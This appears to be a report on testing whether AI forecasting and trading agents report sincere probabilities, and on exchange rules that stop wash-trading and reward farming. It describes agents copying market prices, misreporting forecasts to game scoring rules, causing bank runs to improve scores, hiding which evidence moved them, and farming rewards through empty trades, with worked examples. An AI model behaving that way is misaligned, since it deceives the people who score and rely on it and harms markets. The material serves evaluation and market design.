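The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on one set of questions that a language model had written from news reports. Developers can test for this by training a simple classifier to predict answers from the wording alone. If it does nearly as well as the forecaster, the forecaster's score is little evidence of research or judgement.

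### Repeating a market price

A model that sees a market price may copy it, as GPT-4.5 seems to have done on ForecastBench. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave exactly the market price.

A good forecaster should often agree with a good market, so a close match doesn't prove copying. A better test is to ask models the same question with and without the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 2,916 such pairs from ForecastBench's own runs. On a scale where always answering 0.5 scores 50, the models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models lowered their score by deviating from it.

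Another test is whether mixing the forecast with the market price predicts better than the price alone. A forecast copied from the price adds nothing to the mixture. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that on heavily traded markets, the best mixture gave about a third of the weight to its AI system's forecasts and the rest to the price. This mixture was more accurate than either one alone, even though the system was less accurate than the market. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained information that the price didn't reflect.

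AlphaBet doesn't seem to have copied the crowd's forecasts. It gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did (by geometric mean), up from about half before training. If it had copied them, the two probabilities would have been nearly equal.

Scoring forecasts by how much they improve on the crowd's, as Paleka and colleagues also recommend, exposes copying in an evaluation. It wouldn't discourage copying if used as a training reward, because the market's score is the same for all eight attempts at a question and cancels out when the program subtracts the group's average. Developers who want independent forecasts have to keep the market price out of the evidence.

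### Forecasts that change the event

Scoring rules normally assume that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. Suppose a widely followed agent forecasts the probability that a bank will fail. If it reports less than 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, which then has a 30% chance of failing. If it reports 50% or more, depositors rush to withdraw, and the chance rises to 95%.

| Report | Chance that the bank then fails | Expected Brier score |
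|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 |

Both reports are sincere, because each matches what the agent expects to happen after publishing it. But reporting 0.95 earns a much better expected Brier score, because a bank run makes the outcome easier to predict. If accuracy is worth $100 per point, the agent expects to gain $16.25 by causing the run. It doesn't have to lie or place a trade, as the suspected Bitcoin manipulators did.

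Sometimes no forecast can be right, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of Covid-19 in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A forecast of many infections may lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few may lead it to do nothing, so infections spread. The solution is a conditional forecast, such as "many infections without distancing, few with it". Both halves can be right whatever the government does, provided the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision.

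Scoring these forecasts is harder because only one of the conditions occurs. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the better forecast, and their true chances of success are 50% and 25%. If the agent reports both honestly, the company launches the first product and the agent expects a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If it reports 20% for the first product, the company launches the second, and the agent's honest 25% forecast gives it an expected score of about 0.19. The agent does better by lying, and nobody finds out because the first product never launches.

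Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent this kind of manipulation for every way forecasts might influence decisions, and they offer two alternatives.

One solution is to pay the agent mainly for the company's success and add a small accuracy bonus. If a successful launch earns the agent 1 point and the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), the agent expects 0.65 points from honesty and 0.41 from the lie. For this to work, the company must always choose the product with the better forecast, and the bonus must be smaller than the difference between the products' true chances of success. Even then, only the forecast for the launched product is sure to be honest, because the agent could report 1% for the other product without losing anything.

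The other option is to stop rewarding predictability. The lie about the first product improves the expected Brier score by lowering the part that comes from uncertainty about the event, not from the report. If the company makes many similar decisions, it can estimate the other part, the squared distance between the report and the true probability, and use that alone as the score. The lie then doesn't improve the score, but it doesn't worsen it either unless the company sometimes launches the product with the worse forecast and so tests both forecasts.

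Neither approach fully solves the bank problem. With the second, reports of 0.30 and 0.95 would both get a perfect score, so the agent would no longer gain from a run but would have no reason to avoid one. A single bank also can't provide the repeated outcomes that the estimate needs. Paying the agent when the bank survives would discourage it from starting a run, but the guarantee of an honest forecast assumes one decision-maker with a known goal, and a run depends on the decisions of thousands of worried depositors.

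Training on past events largely avoids the problem, because a model's forecast about the Indian tariffs cannot change a decision the government has already made. Training on open questions prevents answers from leaking, but the forecasts can then influence the outcomes if people see them and act on them. Developers can prevent this by keeping the forecasts private until the questions resolve.

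## Comparing an agent's stated probabilities with its trades

A forecasting score rewards only the number an agent reports. A trading agent also decides what to buy and how much to stake, so its trades are a second source of evidence about its belief. An agent that gives an event a 70% chance and then bets against it may not believe its own report, but it could also have a good reason for the bet or be bad at trading.

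### From a probability to an order

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the step between a forecast and a trade. The team built Raven-Agent, which traded on Polymarket with real money. One part supplies probabilities, either with a language model or by combining other estimates with market prices, and separate fixed rules choose the trades.

For a contract that costs q, pays $1 with probability p and settles in T days, Raven-Agent calculates

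score = (p/q − 1) × 30/T

which is roughly the expected return per month. It keeps up to four contracts with the highest scores and stakes

¼ × (p − q)/(1 − q) × available money

on each, a quarter of the Kelly bet that some Olas traders use. Other rules limit the size of each trade and the total at risk, and close any position that has lost too much.

On 20 March 2026, the agent considered a contract on whether crude oil would settle at $100 or more by the end of the month. The market price implied a 65.4% chance. The agent started from that figure and subtracted 20 percentage points because only the official settlement price counted, 17 because notes on the market's page mentioned oil only above $70, 10 because little time remained, and 0.4 for uninformative comments. That left 18%, so it valued the No contract, which was trading at 34.6 cents, at 82 cents. It proposed betting 18.1% of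 the available money, compared with 72.5% for a full Kelly bet.

Wang and colleagues then applied five trading rules to the same archived forecasts and prices.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Larger stakes for larger gaps | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 if the gap exceeds five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
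| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's filters and stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

A strategy that staked more when the agent disagreed more with the market lost over half the money, so the agent's largest disagreements were often its worst mistakes. Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329 on the trades that had settled and 0.258 on those that passed Raven-Agent's filters, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

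A trader can profit from bad forecasts. If it buys contracts at 30 cents, thinks each has an 80% chance of paying out $1, and wins half of them, its Brier score is 0.34 and its return is 67%.

The 15.9% gain is weak evidence that Raven-Agent's rules work. No single trade accounts for it, but the same 42 trades lost money at equal stakes, and the confidence intervals treat related contracts as independent. A larger set of 132 trades at equal stakes returned 5.9%, which chance could explain.

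### Why good forecasters lose money

Better forecasts don't guarantee a profit either. Wang and colleagues cite Prediction Arena, in which six leading language models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days and lost between 16% and 31%. They also cite a study by Jang and colleagues in which training improved an agent's accuracy but worsened its returns, with the most accurate version losing 14.8%.

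A trader profits only when it is closer to the truth than the price is. Suppose the price and the true probability are both 0.60, and an agent reports 0.55 half the time and 0.65 the other half. These errors add only 0.0025 to its Brier score. But each time it trades, it pays a fair price plus a fee. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test for trading agents, gives Kalshi's fee for accepting a standing offer as

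7% × price × (1 − price)

which is 1.68 cents for a contract at 60 cents. The agent expects to lose that on every contract, or 2.8% of its money when it buys Yes and 4.2% when it buys No at 40 cents.

### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Fees also stop a sensible agent from trading when its belief is close to the market price. At a price of 60 cents, an agent that pays this fee should not trade if its belief is between about 58% and 62%.

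An agent may also believe an event has a 0.70 probability, see a price of 0.60 and still not buy because the contract settles in 300 days. Raven-Agent's formula gives that trade a score of 0.017. A contract at the same price with a forecast of only 0.63 scores 0.15 if it settles in ten days.

Position limits can block a trade the agent would otherwise make, and a cautious agent may stake only a fraction of what its forecast would justify. Poor bet sizing can also make a sincere forecast look weakly held. In Prediction Arena, the models often ignored instructions about risk, and only limits written into the software worked.

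Comparing a model's stated probabilities with its trades is informative only if the model chooses the trades. In the market that Begin and colleagues ran, a formula set each bet from the model's stated confidence and the price. The bets therefore always matched the stated confidence, and comparing them would have tested the formula rather than the model. The same is true of Raven-Agent.

### An agent that sells below its own forecast

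Suppose an agent states 0.70, the price is 0.60 and it sells. After the fee it receives 58.32 cents for a contract it values at 70, an expected loss of 11.68 cents. The report and the sale can both be honest if at least one of these is true:

1. The agent changed its mind between the report and the sale, and its belief is now below about 0.58.
2. The report and the contract concern different events. An agent could put 0.70 on oil touching $100 during the day and much less on an official settlement at that price.
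3. The agent already owned too many contracts. With these numbers, a full Kelly bettor keeps 25% of its money in the contract, so one with $1,000 in total and $500 of it in Yes should sell about half its holding.
4. A loss limit forced the sale. If the agent bought at 80 cents and must sell after losing 20%, it sells at 60 whatever it believes.
5. The agent needs the money for something better, which would have to earn more than 20% by the time this contract settles.
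6. The sale offsets another risk, such as shares that will lose value if the event doesn't happen.

The third, fourth and fifth explanations apply only if the agent already owned Yes contracts. An investigator can rule them out if the trading record shows that the agent opened a new bet against the event.

If none of the six applies, the agent may just have made a mistake. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models, including accurate or well-calibrated ones, often did not bet in the same direction as their beliefs.

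An activity reward does little to explain why the agent sold, because buying would collect the same reward and also earn an expected 8.32 cents. The sale suggests that the agent ignored its forecast, wanted a lower price or was trading with another account of the same owner. The network method used on Polymarket might reveal the last of these.

### Related questions

Evaluators can test a single agent by asking it several questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) develops measures of this consistency, including one based on arbitrage, or riskless profit. For example, suppose an agent gives a rate cut a probability of 0.70 and no cut a probability of 0.40. If it trades at those prices, someone can sell it both contracts for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever the central bank does.

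An agent that enters 0.5 for everything passes this check. It fails the same kind of check on an event with three possible outcomes, because its probabilities then add up to 1.5 rather than 1. But a program that always reports historical frequencies could pass both checks without reading any news.

In their medical experiments, Yamin and colleagues used a harder check, which tests whether an agent's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose an agent gives inflation a 0.4 probability of falling, and gives a rate cut a 0.9 probability if inflation falls and 0.5 if it doesn't. Its overall probability of a cut should then be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. On similar questions about patients, the language models were typically much less consistent than a statistical model trained on the patient data. Even models whose probabilities closely matched their decisions did not necessarily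 pass. A failure may therefore reflect weak probabilistic reasoning rather than a false report.

### The same question under different rewards

A sincere report should stay the same when the payment changes. If it changes, the size of the change can reveal the belief. Suppose an agent reports 0.80 when accuracy is worth $100 per Brier point, and 0.75 when it is worth $200. If the agent also has a fixed incentive to report a high number, doubling the payment for accuracy halves the bias from that incentive. The 0.05 drop in the report means the bias fell from 0.10 to 0.05, so the belief is 0.70. This works only if the agent responds to the payments as the theory predicts.

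Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities with and without telling them that their answers would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the two sets of answers differed about as much as repeated answers to the same prompt. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed substantially more. Neither prompt rewarded misreporting, though, so GPT-5's stable answers don't show that it would give the same probability if it were paid to give a higher one.

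Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways. For example, a threshold of one third can be stated directly, or implied by saying that missing an event is twice as bad as a false alarm, or by offering a bet that wins two points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the right threshold under each description, while weaker models strayed further from it. For the most capable models, a formula fitted to choices under two of the descriptions ranked choices under the third almost perfectly.

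*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) varies the reward for declining to answer. The prompt sets a threshold, t, and gives an abstention the same credit that an answer with probability t of being right would earn on average. A model that is 60% confident should answer when t is 50% and abstain when t is 70%. A model can abstain without following the threshold, so a tester has to compare each abstention with the model's stated confidence.

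Announcing a reward can also affect performance without making a model more or less sincere. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged reports about chips drawn from an urn. Most of them did worse when told that their accuracy would count, but the models improved when they were shown after each round whether the report had been true.

Rewording a prompt can shift an agent's answer even when the payment stays the same. In tests on three small models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompts with a particular attitude raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the models' internal probabilities. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that praising competence led GPT-OSS-20B to make more confident errors, while praising caution reduced them. A tester should therefore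 repeat the original prompt and try a neutral rewording before attributing a change to the reward.

The size of an agent's bet can show how confident it is when its answer alone does not. In a pilot with fictional money, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) found that bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, while small bets were much less reliable. Betting did not significantly improve accuracy.

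Paying agents for both their reports and their trades can create a new conflict of interest. The agents in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) placed orders and also earned five units of cash for each price forecast that came within 2.5 units of the market price. An agent whose orders moved the price could have earned the bonus partly by pushing the price towards its own forecast.

### Trading without the activity reward

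Removing an activity reward shows which trades depend on it. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, the fee is 1.68 cents and each trade earns a reward of 2 cents. An agent that believes the probability is 0.61 expects to gain 1.32 cents from buying one contract, but would expect to lose 0.68 cents without the reward. It stops buying when the reward ends, even though its purchases were consistent with its belief.

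An agent with no opinion also stops trading when the reward is removed. If it accepts the market price as fair, it expects to make 0.32 cents per trade with the reward and lose 1.68 cents without it. To tell this agent from one that trades on its opinion, a tester could collect forecasts separately and check which side the discontinued trades were on. If 90% matched the forecast, the agent was probably using its opinion, and if only half did, the forecast probably had no influence.

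The best design would run two copies of an agent at the same time, with the same money and news, and reward only one for activity. Published evidence is much weaker, because Polystrat's rewards ended during the change to Polymarket's wallet system.

### New evidence

An agent that has a belief should change it when it learns something relevant. For example, an agent might forecast 0.70 and think an upcoming poll is equally likely to be good or bad. If a good poll would raise its forecast to 0.80, a bad one should lower it to 0.60. Otherwise the agent would expect its forecast to rise or fall on average, and it should already have changed it.

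*From Drift to Coherence* tested a related property by having models answer the same question repeatedly. Their predictions drifted at first, even though they had received no new information. Small movements after a news story therefore need a comparison with repeated answers that include no story. (*AGM-Bench* applies formal rules of belief revision to models that receive contradictory information.)

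A tester could also remove evidence. According to Raven-Agent's record, the settlement rule lowered its oil forecast by 20 points, so a tester could delete that rule and see whether the forecast rises by about that much.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast from news articles. When they removed an article that strongly affected the forecast, the written reasoning failed to reflect the change in 23% of cases. When they inserted a fabricated article, the model concealed its influence only 2.9% of the time. The explanations were therefore an unreliable guide to which evidence affected the forecasts.

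An agent can respond to evidence and still misreport its belief. For example, an agent that always adds 0.10 to its belief will still raise its forecast after good news. Checking whether forecasts respond to evidence is better at detecting reports that don't depend on the agent's belief, such as a fixed 0.5 or a copied market price that doesn't reflect news only the agent has seen.

### Looking inside the model

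Testers who can read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can look for its belief there. They usually train a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from those numbers, without changing the model.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to estimate whether a forecast would be correct. The probes' probabilities were better calibrated than the ones the model stated. When the researchers removed or added evidence, changes in the probes' estimates correlated at 0.57 with changes in the model's behaviour, compared with 0.22 for changes in its written reasoning. The probes also predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases.

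In a larger version of the model, the answer and its confidence were mostly fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. Smolin and Wilder traced a large share of variation to reasoning, but the two findings can both be true if a model's answers to the same case don't vary much to begin with.

A probe trained on outcomes may find information that the model contains but never uses. The probes do track changes in behaviour, which partly answers this objection. Yamin and colleagues add that training a probe on known answers brings in outside information, so its output is hard to read directly as the model's own belief. Even a real difference between the probe's output and the model's stated probability could be an honest error in judging the evidence rather than a lie.

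Researchers can avoid part of this problem when they know the right belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from 40 artificial processes, for which researchers can calculate the correct probabilities at every step. Simple probes recovered these probabilities from the models' activations better than they recovered shuffled or random ones. Researchers have no such correct probabilities for an election, and outsiders can't inspect a closed model's activations.

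### Why consistency is not proof

If the same belief drives an agent's stated probabilities and its trades, the two should agree over many questions once an investigator allows for trading costs, limits and ordinary noise. Persistent disagreement that these factors don't explain is evidence against sincerity, while agreement is much weaker evidence for it.

Yamin and colleagues test whether an agent's decisions contain information missing from its reported probabilities. They point out that an agent that reports random numbers and makes unrelated random decisions would pass, because neither contains any information. They therefore also check whether higher reported probabilities lead to different choices. Choices clearly differed in 9 of 16 combinations of model and medical task. The result was inconclusive in six, and Llama 4 Scout failed the check on one task.

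They prove that an outsider who doesn't know the agent's preferences can test only these two conditions from its reports, choices and outcomes. An agent that meets both conditions behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent that believes those reports, whether or not the agent being tested believes them.

An agent that farms rewards can easily pass this comparison. If it believes an event has a 0.70 probability, it could buy a thousand contracts at 60 cents each, splitting them into a thousand orders to collect a reward for each order. Every order would be consistent with its forecast. A sincere agent can still make bad forecasts, choose bad stakes and give answers that contradict each other.

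### What rewards cannot guarantee

Training an agent to be honest would make some of these tests unnecessary, but Friedl and colleagues proved that rewards for behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent thinks most likely. A developer can reward correct answers when someone can check them, but cannot directly reward an answer for matching the agent's belief when only the answer is visible.

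Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest agent then earns full reward in training, and so does an agent that has learned to predict what the evaluator will accept. If the training method doesn't favour one over the other, it may produce the second agent, which will start giving dishonest answers where the evaluator is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts that nobody scores. Suppose one agent always reports its belief, while another does so only on questions that will be scored and adds 0.10 to its belief on the rest to please its owner. Both agents receive identical scores, so training on those scores can't favor the first over the second.

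The theorem shows that training may produce a dishonest agent, not that it probably will. It assumes that the agent is fully capable in training, correctly perceives its inputs and describes the world with the same variables as the developers. It also assumes that the training method does not favor one equally capable agent over another. A method that used the agent's activations as well as its answers might do so, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on such methods.

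If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, a stronger conclusion holds, which is that every fully capable agent learns to imitate the evaluator. The proof of this assumes that an answer affects only the reward, so it doesn't directly cover a trader whose orders move prices.

Rewarding truth rewards honesty when the check is reliable. A referee whose calls all go to a perfect video review does best by calling what he thinks most likely. This can still hold if the review makes random errors. If it is wrong 10% of the time, a referee who is 70% sure of an offside has a 66% chance of credit for calling it and a 34% chance for not calling it. An agent that is capable and has enough information to know the answer is also honest exactly when what it says is true.

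Public events with clear outcomes are close to this favourable case, and a proper scoring rule extends it from plain answers to probabilities. Predictable settlement errors remove the advantage. Suppose an agent believes there is a 20% chance that oil will officially settle above $100, but knows that the program resolving the contract often misreads headlines. If the agent puts the total chance of a Yes payout at 60%, it gets the best expected score by reporting 60% rather than 20%.

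## Market rules that stop paying for empty trades

An agent that farms rewards can pass every test of whether its trades match its forecasts. A market that pays for activity therefore needs rules that work regardless of what its traders believe. The simplest aim is to make empty trades lose money.

### A round trip that costs nothing

An LMSR market charges each trader the change in a running total, so anyone who buys contracts and sells them straight back gets the whole price back. With b = 100 and a price of 0.50, buying 50 Yes contracts costs

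100 · ln(e^0.5 + 1) − 100 · ln 2 = $28.09

and raises the price to 0.62. Selling them returns $28.09 and brings the price back to 0.50. The trader has added about $56 to the recorded volume and ends up with no position.

If the sponsor pays a 1% reward on volume, each round trip earns 56 cents without risk, and a program can repeat it all day. A 1% trading fee would cancel the reward, and a 2% fee would make each round trip lose 56 cents.

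More generally, farming doesn't pay if

r ≤ f + l + h

where everything is per dollar of recorded volume. The reward, r, includes whatever the owner's accounts receive on both sides of a trade. On the cost side, f is the fees that the owner doesn't get back, l is the expected loss to outsiders who intercept the trades, and h is the cost of tying up money. These have to be the costs of the cheapest scheme a farmer can find. What an ordinary trader pays is irrelevant.

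LooksRare, a marketplace for NFTs (unique digital items such as artworks), broke this condition. Each day it divided a fixed number of its own tokens among traders in proportion to their trading volume. *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2022) describes two accounts that passed one NFT back and forth eight times in less than an hour, for a total of 5,734 ether, or about $19 million. Fees were 2% of that volume and the reward was 7.7%, so the accounts' owner made a profit of $1.1 million. In data up to January 2022, wash trades made up 85% of LooksRare's volume, compared with 0.5% at OpenSea, a larger marketplace that paid no such reward.

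Rarible, which used the same kind of formula, had only 2.6%, so a volume reward doesn't always attract this much farming. La Morgia and colleagues calculated that about 80% of the LooksRare schemes made a profit, but they counted all the tokens an account claimed next, which may include rewards for honest trades.

A fixed reward pool eventually limits farming, because each extra trade dilutes the reward. If the pool is worth $100,000 a day and the cheapest wash trade costs 2% of its value, farming pays until the day's volume reaches $5 million. That volume reflects the size of the pool and is little guide to how many people want to trade. LooksRare later raised its fees and limited its daily rewards, but according to *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022), many users seemed to keep exploiting the system.

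### What Polymarket's fees changed

Trading fees are the most direct remedy because a farmer pays them on every trade. Polymarket introduced its first fee on 5 January 2026, for fifteen-minute cryptocurrency price contracts, and extended fees to most categories on 30 March, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Fee Rollout Drives 10X Revenue Jump*. The January fee was aimed at fast traders who profited from outdated prices, rather than at wash traders. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* reports that it could reach 3.15% on a 50-cent contract, enough to make that strategy unprofitable.

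Under the rules that applied until 20 November 2026, Polymarket charged the trader who accepted a standing offer

fee = C × rate × p × (1 − p)

where C is the number of contracts and p their price. The rate was 4% for politics, 5% for sports and 7% for cryptocurrency. Because the fee shrinks towards both ends of the price range, so does the cost of fake volume.

| Price of a politics contract | Fee on 1 million contracts |
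|---|---|
| 0.50 | $10,000 |
| 0.90 | $3,600 |
| 0.99 | $396 |
| 0.999 | $40 |

This formula gives farmers another reason to prefer contracts whose outcome is nearly certain. A flat fee of a tenth of a cent per contract would raise the cost of trading at 0.999 from $40 to $1,000, but it would also add 10% to the price of a one-cent contract for people who sincerely want to bet on an unlikely outcome. Markets on geopolitics had no fee, so anyone farming for an airdrop could move there.

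Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, used the staggered introduction of fees as a natural experiment, comparing markets with fees to markets that did not have them yet. The share of trades that formed closed loops, their stand-in for wash trading, fell by only 0.036 percentage points. The small drop doesn't show that fees are useless, because most markets had no wash trading to begin with, and the average would barely move even if fees ended it everywhere else. The measure also misses schemes that keep passing contracts to new wallets, and Qin and Yang warn that nobody has checked it against confirmed cases.

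The fees seem to have hurt honest traders. Qin and Yang estimate that the fees widened the spread by 0.8 cents. Order flow also became more one-sided, as it would if casual traders left and better-informed ones stayed. The spread estimate looks too large, though, because the median spread in their yearly data rose by only about 0.1 cents between 2025 and 2026, and they say that some of their statistical results are implausibly strong. In *Polymarket Fee Rollout*, pineanalytics put the average fee at 0.76% of the money takers spent and judged the effect on existing markets slightly negative to negligible.

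Polymarket's fee, like Kalshi's, discourages small corrections to a price. The politics fee is tiny when the outcome is nearly certain, about 0.04 cents per contract at a price of 0.99, but *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) points out that it can still matter for annualised returns when settlement is close.

### Rebates that give the fee back

A fee stops farming only to the extent that the exchange keeps it. From 28 May 2026, Polymarket's *Taker Rebate Program* returned between 3% and 50% of fees to takers, depending on their trading over the past 30 days, and paid one-time bonuses of $10 to $25,000 for reaching each new tier. It measured trading by weighted volume:

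weighted volume = C × p × (1 − p) × w

where w is a weight for each category. Since the fee contains the same p × (1 − p), the price cancels out, and each dollar of weighted volume costs rate/w in fees whatever contract the farmer chooses. That removes the advantage of trading near certainty. The cheapest categories, such as weather and culture, had a rate of 5% and a weight of 1.7, which makes 2.9 cents.

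The top tier required $10 million of weighted volume. Suppose one owner reached it within 30 days by trading between two wallets, and the wallet that posted the offers received the standard 25% maker rebate on the fees it generated.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees paid | −$294,100 |
| Taker rebates on the way up | +$110,600 |
| Bonuses for new tiers | +$34,300 |
| Maker rebates | +$73,500 |
| Result | −$75,700 |

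The scheme loses money, so these payments meet the condition. But Polymarket reserved the right to multiply weighted volume in selected categories. A fourfold multiplier would have cut the fees needed and turned the loss into a gain of about $6,800.

Referral payments could cause a larger problem. Pineanalytics's revenue range implies that these payments could take up to about 30% of fees. If an owner at the top tier could refer a second wallet and collect all three payments on a politics trade, they would get back 105% of the fee. Polymarket may not have allowed that combination, and its terms let it withdraw rebates for wash trading. Still, an exchange has to add up the payments from all its programmes to tell whether farming is profitable.

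Polymarket changed its rules again in November and says the maker rebate now depends on the maker's own volume over the past 30 days. A farmer will aim for the best tier, so the exchange should check the condition at that tier. The same applies to Gemini's *Taker Rewards Program*, which since 1 November has paid cash for volume on its prediction market, with new tiers starting at $50,000.

dYdX, an exchange for perpetual futures, wrote the condition into its rules. Its trading rewards cannot exceed 90% of the net fees on a trade, so someone trading with themselves loses at least a tenth of the fee each time. Honest traders still get a large discount. The cap doesn't cover other payments for the same trade, however, and dYdX set aside another $20 million in tokens for a launch programme.

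### Excluding flagged trades

dYdX hired Chaos Labs, the firm that had also estimated wash trading on Polymarket, to keep farmers out of the launch programme. Chaos Labs searched for groups of accounts whose trades went round in circles with little change in ownership. Its staff then reviewed the flagged accounts, and dYdX left the suspicious trades out when it calculated rewards. In the first season the firm flagged $0.5 billion of $9.8 billion in volume, from 11 of 2,357 traders.

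That is far below the wash trading on LooksRare. The fees and the threat of exclusion may have deterred farmers, but the search may also have missed some. When Sirolly and colleagues ran a different algorithm, which looks for closed cycles, on Polymarket, it missed much of the volume their own method flagged. Chaos Labs doesn't report how many honest traders it excluded.

Excluding detected wash trades from rewards is a poor deterrent when wash trading is free. Suppose fake volume costs k per dollar traded and earns a reward of r per dollar unless the exchange catches it. If the exchange catches a fraction d, farming is profitable whenever (1 − d) × r exceeds k. With a 1% reward and a 0.2% cost, the exchange has to catch at least 80% of the fake volume to remove the profit. With no cost, farming is profitable even if the exchange catches 99%. Sirolly and colleagues recommend that Polymarket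 exclude wash trades from its airdrop. This would avoid paying for the wash trades it identifies, but it would deter future farming much more effectively in markets with fees.

Market makers and owners of fast bots that mostly trade with other fast bots are most at risk of a false accusation. Publishing the exact rule would let them check their own trading, but it would let farmers do the same. Chaos Labs keeps its formula secret, which makes an appeal harder.

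### Deposits and holding periods

An exchange can raise the penalty by demanding a deposit that a trader loses if caught. Suppose a farmer stands to collect $100 and has a 20% chance of getting caught, which would cost both the reward and the deposit. The deposit must be at least $400 to make farming unprofitable. An honest trader with a 2% chance of a false accusation then risks an expected $10, and one who doesn't have $400 can't take part. Farmers can use a few small accounts to learn what triggers the detector before they commit more money. (A deposit that comes back regardless, like most of what an Olas owner stakes, costs only the use of the money and any fall in the token's price.)

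Under a holding rule, a trade earns no reward unless the trader keeps the position for some time. This stops the simple round trip, since the price may move before the trader can sell. But a farmer can avoid that risk by buying 50 Yes and 50 No contracts in the same LMSR market, which together cost exactly $50 and pay $50 at settlement. With a 1% reward on purchases and interest at 4% a year, holding both for a week earns a 50-cent reward and costs about 4 cents in interest. The exchange can refuse to reward offsetting positions in one account, but the farmer can put the Yes contracts in one wallet and the No contracts in another.

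dYdX's earlier reward formula combined fees paid with open interest, so traders had to hold positions as well as trade. dYdX Foundation argued that both were expensive to game. That is true of the fees. Open interest is cheaper to fake by taking both sides of a bet, as the MAY wallets did. The honest trader who suffers from a holding rule is often the most useful one, who buys on news at 50 cents, sells at 70 an hour later and has moved the price to where it belongs.

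### Identity checks

Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts, which matters most for airdrops with a minimum or a cap per wallet. They don't prevent the LMSR round trip, which requires only one account.

A ban on self-trading does little without identity checks, because one person can trade between several wallets. Polymarket has blocked trades within a single wallet since April 2023, yet most of the wash trading that Sirolly and colleagues detected came later. Identity checks would let Polymarket extend the ban to all of an owner's wallets. They would still not reveal agreements between friends or accounts rented from strangers, which Sirolly and colleagues note is why regulated exchanges struggle with collusion.

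Identity checks exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to trade anonymously. For AI agents, the exchange has to verify the owner, since a thousand agents with separate names may all send their rewards to the same person. Limiting each owner to one agent would hurt developers who want to compare several honest forecasters.

### Paying for a better price

A sponsor could base the reward on whether a trade moved the price towards the actual outcome. In the LMSR, a trader who moves the price of the winning contract from p₀ to p₁ already earns

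b · ln(p₁/p₀)

which is negative if the trade made the price worse. A 10% bonus on this amount, with losses counted as well as gains, has the same effect on incentives as raising b from 100 to 110. A round trip still earns nothing.

A sponsor that pays traders a share of their gains has to count their losses too. Suppose it pays 10% of every gain and ignores losses. One wallet buys 50 Yes contracts, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.62, and a second wallet with the same owner buys 50 No contracts, moving it back. The first wallet gains $21.91 if the event happens, and the second gains $28.09 if it doesn't. Either way, the other wallet's loss cancels the gain, but the owner collects a bonus of $2.19 or $2.81 for trades that gave the market no information.

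Even with losses counted, some good forecasters do badly under this payment. Someone who correctly raises a price from 0.50 to 0.70 loses money 30% of the time, and it may take hundreds of independent questions for skill to outweigh luck. Market makers earn nothing from it, although others trade on their offers. A trader can also earn it by copying a news headline a second before everyone else, or by changing the outcome, as the Bitcoin traders are suspected of doing.

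### Paying for evidence

A price shows what traders believe but not why. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that also pays traders for the evidence behind their beliefs. A trader can submit a probability, evidence or both.

The design starts from the LMSR and replaces the constant b with a number β that falls as the total quality of the evidence, R, rises. Better evidence therefore makes the market less liquid. A trader's payoff is

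β(R₁) · ln p₁ − β(R₀) · ln p₀

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the previous trader and this one gave to the actual outcome, and R₀ and R₁ are the quality of the evidence before and after the submission.

Suppose a trader leaves the probability at 0.50 and submits evidence that lowers β from 100 to 90. Since ln 0.5 is −0.693, the payoff is 10 × 0.693 = $6.93, whichever outcome occurs. At a market probability of 0.90, the same evidence would earn an expected $3.25. Evidence pays the most when the market is most uncertain, and a cautious trader can earn this payoff without betting.

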